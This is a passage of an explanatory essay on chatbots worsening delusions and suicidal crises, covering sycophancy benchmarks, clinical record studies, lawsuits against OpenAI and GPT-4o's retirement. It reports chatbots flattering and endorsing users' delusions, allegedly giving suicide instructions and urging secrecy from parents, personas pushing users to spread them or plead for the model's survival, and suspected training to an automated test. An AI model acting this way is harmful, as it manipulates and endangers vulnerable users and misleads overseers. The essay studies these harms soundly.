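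In *AI Craziness Notes*, Mowshowitz compared Hua's test with Spiral-Bench, which also uses simulated conversations, of 20 turns each. Claude 4 Sonnet did well on Hua's test but worse than GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench. Hua's characters were in distress, often after a divorce or a lost job, while those in Spiral-Bench were closer to internet crackpots. Mowshowitz thought that Sonnet reinforces particular kinds of ideas, while GPT-4o reinforces anything. A model's score therefore depends heavily on the simulated user.

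*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) also used simulated conversations and concluded that all current models have "psychogenic potential", meaning they could bring on psychosis. That conclusion is too strong, because a simulated user cannot fall ill. These tests are relevant to the claim that chatbots worsen existing illness, but they measure only the model's behavior, not its effect on a patient.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use. It drew on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. The researchers had other models reply to each of the user's messages, given the same preceding conversation, and GPT-5.1 judged the new replies. The original replies scored 86.2% on behaviours that feed delusions, such as endorsing them, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o when the researchers ran it again and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

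The drop from 86.2% to 50.3% is mostly because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, and rerunning a model's worst conversations will usually give better results. Comparing the two reruns is fairer, and still shows a large improvement. Progress was not steady, though, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 32.3%. Long conversations also remained a problem. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in suicidal users from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short test can therefore make a model look safer than it is for the people who talk to it most.

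None of this shows what the replies did to the users. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for an effect in real logs, where 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, against 15.3% of the users'. It compared a statistical model in which each side influences the other with one that leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. The usual measure is twice the difference in log-likelihood, which is how well each version fits the data:

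2 × (130,192.91 − 128,698.67) ≈ 2,988

That is a very large improvement in fit, so a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's later ones. This is the best evidence from conversations that chatbots worsen existing delusions. But it doesn't come from an experiment, and something else, such as a worsening illness or several sleepless nights, could be causing the delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot.

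Research on healthy people is relevant to whether chatbots can start delusions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident without bringing them closer to the right answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulations to show that a chatbot's selective agreement can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly, if they don't realise it is flattering them.

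For example, someone might give an idea odds of 1 to 1,000 and treat each supportive reply as twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Ten such replies multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the idea now seems slightly more likely than not. If the chatbot would have agreed anyway, its replies were not evidence for the idea. A healthy person could plausibly acquire a strange belief this way, but being too sure about a puzzle is very different from psychosis, which usually involves much more than one false belief.

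### What the patients' records show

The most useful clinical study so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026). They searched the December 2022 to April 2026 records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 whose psychosis had apparently been worsened by chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients, had become the focus of the delusions in 6, and had brought on new symptoms in 3 who were previously healthy. The remaining patient fitted none of these categories.

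This was a first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28 patients, but 24 of the 28 had previously had outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. Most had therefore been unwell in some way before, so the first episodes are weak evidence that chatbots start psychosis. The researchers suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Another 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, which is the clearest sign that AI can supply the content of a delusion even for someone who hasn't talked to it.

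Bergson and colleagues note that their rate of 0.013% resembles OpenAI's figures, but the match means very little because their rate is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's closest figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages. They also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period covers more than half of the study, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

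In a similar search, Østergaard's group in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients. It found 38 whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, most often by worsening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Østergaard thinks many more cases went unrecorded, since doctors record only what they ask about or hear. He also thinks part of the rise in recorded cases comes from staff paying more attention, and the researchers say they have not shown a direct causal link.

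Individual case reports can at least show what the chatbot wrote. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the chatbot made his illness worse rather than starting it.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the present evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair standard of proof, but the evidence that they worsen psychosis is stronger than the evidence that they cause it. Clinicians in the United States, Denmark and Britain have recorded apparent worsening in patients, and the transcripts show chatbots endorsing patients' delusions. The evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic consists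 of 3 patients at Vanderbilt and 6 friends or relatives of blog readers.

OpenAI could test this better than any hospital because it can run A/B tests. If it randomly assigned users to two versions of ChatGPT and ran the same detector on both groups, false alarms would affect both about equally. With five million users in each group and a rate of 0.07%, it would expect to flag about 3,500 users a week in each, enough to detect a 10% difference. The test would miss people who stop using ChatGPT when they fall ill, and a version might change what users reveal rather than their health. It would still be the most direct test of whether a more flattering model makes more people unwell.

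### What Mowshowitz wanted done

By the autumn of 2025, Mowshowitz was making finer distinctions than he had in May. In *AI Craziness Notes* he discussed Adele Lopez's proposal that much of what people called AI psychosis was "parasitic AI", in which a chatbot takes on a persona that persuades its user to spread it, for instance by starting online forums or campaigning for AI rights. Most of the users involved are not psychotic. Lopez found the pattern far less common before GPT-4o's update of 27 March, and Mowshowitz thought the problem was subsiding as the absurdities accumulated and GPT-5 took over.

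In October he called "AI psychosis" a somewhat misleading name for everything from encouraging cranks to causing actual psychotic breaks. He still considered GPT-4o the biggest source of trouble, but he did not blame chatbots for every tragedy. Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie had talked to ChatGPT before she killed herself. He thought ChatGPT could have done more to help her, but that her death seemed to be in spite of it.

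He also rejected the idea that chatbots should end any conversation about suicide. He argued that most such conversations begin with the model urging the person to seek help, and that many of these people had already turned to others and got no answer. He said he would be very surprised if chatbots did net harm across all these conversations, although he accepted that long ones can go very wrong. Nobody has the data to check this. Ending these conversations would also do nothing for users who are deluded but not suicidal, who he thought were most of the problem.

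Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's October changes clear progress. The company said that unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations had fallen by 65% in real use, and that the new GPT-5 passed 92% of an automated test, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians comparing the new model with GPT-4o found only 39% fewer undesired answers. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had, in effect, trained for the automated test. He also worried that the company was focusing on defensible answers once someone was visibly in trouble, when much of the damage might already have happened.

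He was harsher about Anthropic, because he expected more of it. When Anthropic added memory to Claude that month, it instructed the model not to let users become attached to or dependent on it, and listed remarks such as "talking to you helps" as possible warning signs. Mowshowitz thought this would spoil many harmless conversations to prevent a problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the least sycophantic models, hardly had. If Anthropic was worried, he wrote, it should use a separate program to look for dangerous conversations and leave the others alone. He did like another new instruction, never to apply a remembered preference for excessive praise.

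## What do the lawsuits claim, and what became of GPT-4o?

The best-known lawsuit is Raine v. OpenAI, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They are suing OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm a defective product does even if it took reasonable care.

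The Raines rely on months of conversations that began in September 2024. As Fortune (2025) reported, they allege that ChatGPT gave Adam instructions for suicide, helped him write a note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt.

Adam died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began rolling out the April update it later withdrew, so that update played no part in his death. He may have used the 27 March version, which users were already calling too flattering, but only for his last two weeks. The case is therefore about GPT-4o's general design and safeguards.

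The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but the second count doesn't separate encouragement from advice to call a crisis line. The family's allegation about OpenAI's moderation system is more troubling. ChatGPT includes a moderation model that users don't see, and the family alleges that the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. If that is right, OpenAI had the means to notice that Adam was in danger, even if no employee saw the flags.

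OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the full logs showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts since long before he used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing the safeguards.

The argument about the terms of use is the weakest, because under product law companies generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is very foreseeable that a teenager will ignore the terms. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter more, since they bear on whether he would have died anyway, but a company can still be liable for making a vulnerable person worse. ChatGPT could have done everything the Raines allege even if it also recommended help 100 times.

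### The later suits

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Their central allegation, according to Fortune (2025), is that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four suits concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin survived and are suing for themselves. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says the survivors developed delusional disorders and suffered harms such as involuntary commitment, debt and damage to their careers.

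The four families also claim negligence per se, which means using a breach of a safety law to help prove negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists the laws involved. All four families cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also cite the state's manslaughter law. It will be hard to prove that the company acted deliberately, because its model wrote the words.

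Mowshowitz discussed these suits that month in *AI Craziness: Additional Suicide Lawsuits and The Fate of GPT-4o*. He still did not think a model must always follow the standard defensive practices when someone is suicidal, especially reporting the user. But he thought it fair to insist that the model not actively encourage suicide.

That is a narrower duty than many of the plaintiffs want. But discouraging a boy from confiding in his parents would be a serious failure even by Mowshowitz's standard, if it happened as the Raines allege.

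Two of the lawsuits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after increasingly delusional conversations with ChatGPT. According to Briefly's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges*, the chatbot told him to trust nobody but itself. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate, and Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court.

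California's product law protects bystanders as well as users, so it covers Adams even though she was not talking to ChatGPT, and nobody can say she misused it. But her estate has to explain why OpenAI should pay for a crime that someone else committed. Soelberg's estate has to persuade a jury to compensate it even though he committed that crime.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, strict liability won't apply and the plaintiffs will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. ChatGPT fits neither category neatly because it is much the same software for everyone, like a manufactured product, but writes each reply for one person, as an adviser would.

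The plaintiffs respond by criticizing the design as well as particular replies. Psychiatric Times (2026) quotes their claim that the harm was predictable and came from "deliberate design choices". Their lawyers listed those choices in a memorandum published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The choices include a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going and constant availability.

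California has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI should be able to defend memory and constant availability under the second test, since many people want both and a crisis can happen at any hour.

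Sycophancy is a better target, because OpenAI's own Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. OpenAI also admitted that it launched the April update despite its testers' doubts. The admission can't show that the version Adam Raine used was defective, but it might help later plaintiffs argue that the company put users' approval ahead of warnings.

A failure-to-warn claim depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, and when. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, points out that the company said in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That was four months after Adam's death, so his parents need evidence that OpenAI knew earlier. The internal warnings alleged in the November suits could be that evidence, if documents support the allegation. The plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have made a difference, which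 is hard when the user is already deluded.

Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The plaintiffs must show that ChatGPT was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, but courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are not responsible. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* warns that people feel an almost desperate need to blame something after a suicide, and that they previously blamed cyberbullying, social media and even Amazon. This is a good reason to be wary of a complaint that rests on timing alone, but a weaker objection to one with months of transcripts, because jurors can read what the chatbot wrote and how the person responded.

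The delusion cases may be harder to prove than Raine. The lawyers assert in their memorandum that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", and Fortune reported that some of the November plaintiffs claim to have had no earlier mental health problems. The clinical evidence that chatbots cause psychosis is weakest for such people. A plaintiff who was already ill would have to show how much of the illness ChatGPT caused.

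### From 12 cases to 33

On 14 November 2025, the lawyers for the seven new suits asked for a single judge to handle them together with Raine. They argued that the cases had the same defendants, the same product "(and even version)" and the same likely defences. "Version" is imprecise here because OpenAI had changed GPT-4o repeatedly. A plaintiff who complains of sycophancy will need to show which version they were talking to and how it behaved at the time.

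Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, creating the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. His order covers 12 suits, including First County Bank's. Some accounts give 13, probably because the plaintiffs' spreadsheet also included a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Murphy left that suit out because he had no evidence of proper notice.

OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Murphy paused every case until a new judge took over, which suited OpenAI because it had already asked for a stay. The Raines had filed more than two months before the November plaintiffs and had the most to lose from waiting.

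In April 2026, a federal ruling let one of the Soelberg cases proceed but did not find that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. In August, the plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding got lead counsel to act for the whole group on shared questions. By 1 December, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and The San Francisco Focal still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central legal question. A ruling that holds an AI company directly liable would probably bring many more suits, according to a commentator quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

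On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states had coordinated and prepared with the same outside lawyers. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

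The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

A claim of deception depends mostly on whether what OpenAI told the public was true, so the states may not have to prove why any particular person died. To show manipulation, though, they have to prove more than a bad design, because training on user approval can produce flattery that nobody intended.

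### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o before most of these suits began. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, which surprised Willison (2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Users almost immediately filled Reddit with complaints. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that some users were upset about broken workflows, while others felt they had lost a friend.

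Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake in a post reproduced in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking this for about a year.

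Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He wished in theory that OpenAI had stood its ground, but agreed that it had little choice after the outcry. He found GPT-4o "pretty toxic" and would have been glad to see it go, though he reminded himself that he was not its target audience. He was troubled that OpenAI had not seen the reaction coming. The company had given users no warning and no chance to try GPT-5 before switching them to it, and many found the new model curt.

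He also compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 blind and preferred GPT-5 by 11 to 9, though he usually hated both. The twenty comparisons used single answers, so they couldn't reproduce the months of conversation that some people missed about GPT-4o. When Altman promised to make GPT-5 warmer, Mowshowitz feared that GPT-4o's sycophancy would return in the new model.

In late October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. Three months later, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT by 13 February 2026 (Futurism). OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure understates the demand because people on the free plan could not choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. During a live podcast with Altman that month, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, according to Fortune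 (2026).

The best argument for keeping GPT-4o is that taking it away could hurt the people who relied on it most. One user Mowshowitz quotes said it had calmed her during rocket attacks. The Decoder cites Anina Lampret, a former family therapist with an AI companion, who feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides. Other users simply preferred GPT-4o's creative writing. Another worry was that a less careful company would offer attached users a substitute.

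Others saw the attachment as part of the problem. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, found it "hair raising" that many of the messages begging him to save GPT-4o had clearly been written by GPT-4o. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought the protests were what one would expect if OpenAI had made real progress against sycophancy and manipulation. He warned other companies that boundless devotion to a model comes with stories of psychosis, and perhaps eventually violence when the company replaces it.

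The case for retiring GPT-4o seems stronger, given how much better later models did when researchers tested them on conversations with deluded users. But it should be retired carefully, because users who depend on a model need more than two weeks' notice, especially after its maker has told them it has no plans to remove the model.

Some users wanted OpenAI to do more than keep the model in ChatGPT. In *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user asked the company to preserve a snapshot and eventually release it for anyone to run. A release would protect users from another sudden removal, but OpenAI could no longer correct or withdraw the model.

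A reader of Hyperdimensional reported that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, answered a hint of suicide with enthusiastic encouragement. The reader was commenting on an essay about Raine and tort law by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The reader was testing the model for a contest to find failures, so the result doesn't show how it usually behaves. But a family harmed by a downloaded model might have no company running the service to sue.

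The improvements in later models could also matter in court. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines could therefore point to GPT-5 as evidence that a safer design was possible, but if it is only a service, they may not be able to use GPT-5 to prove negligence.

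Retiring GPT-4o has not stopped new suits. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a case over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he became suicidal. They date these events to late March 2026, six weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so they will have to show that a newer model was defective too.
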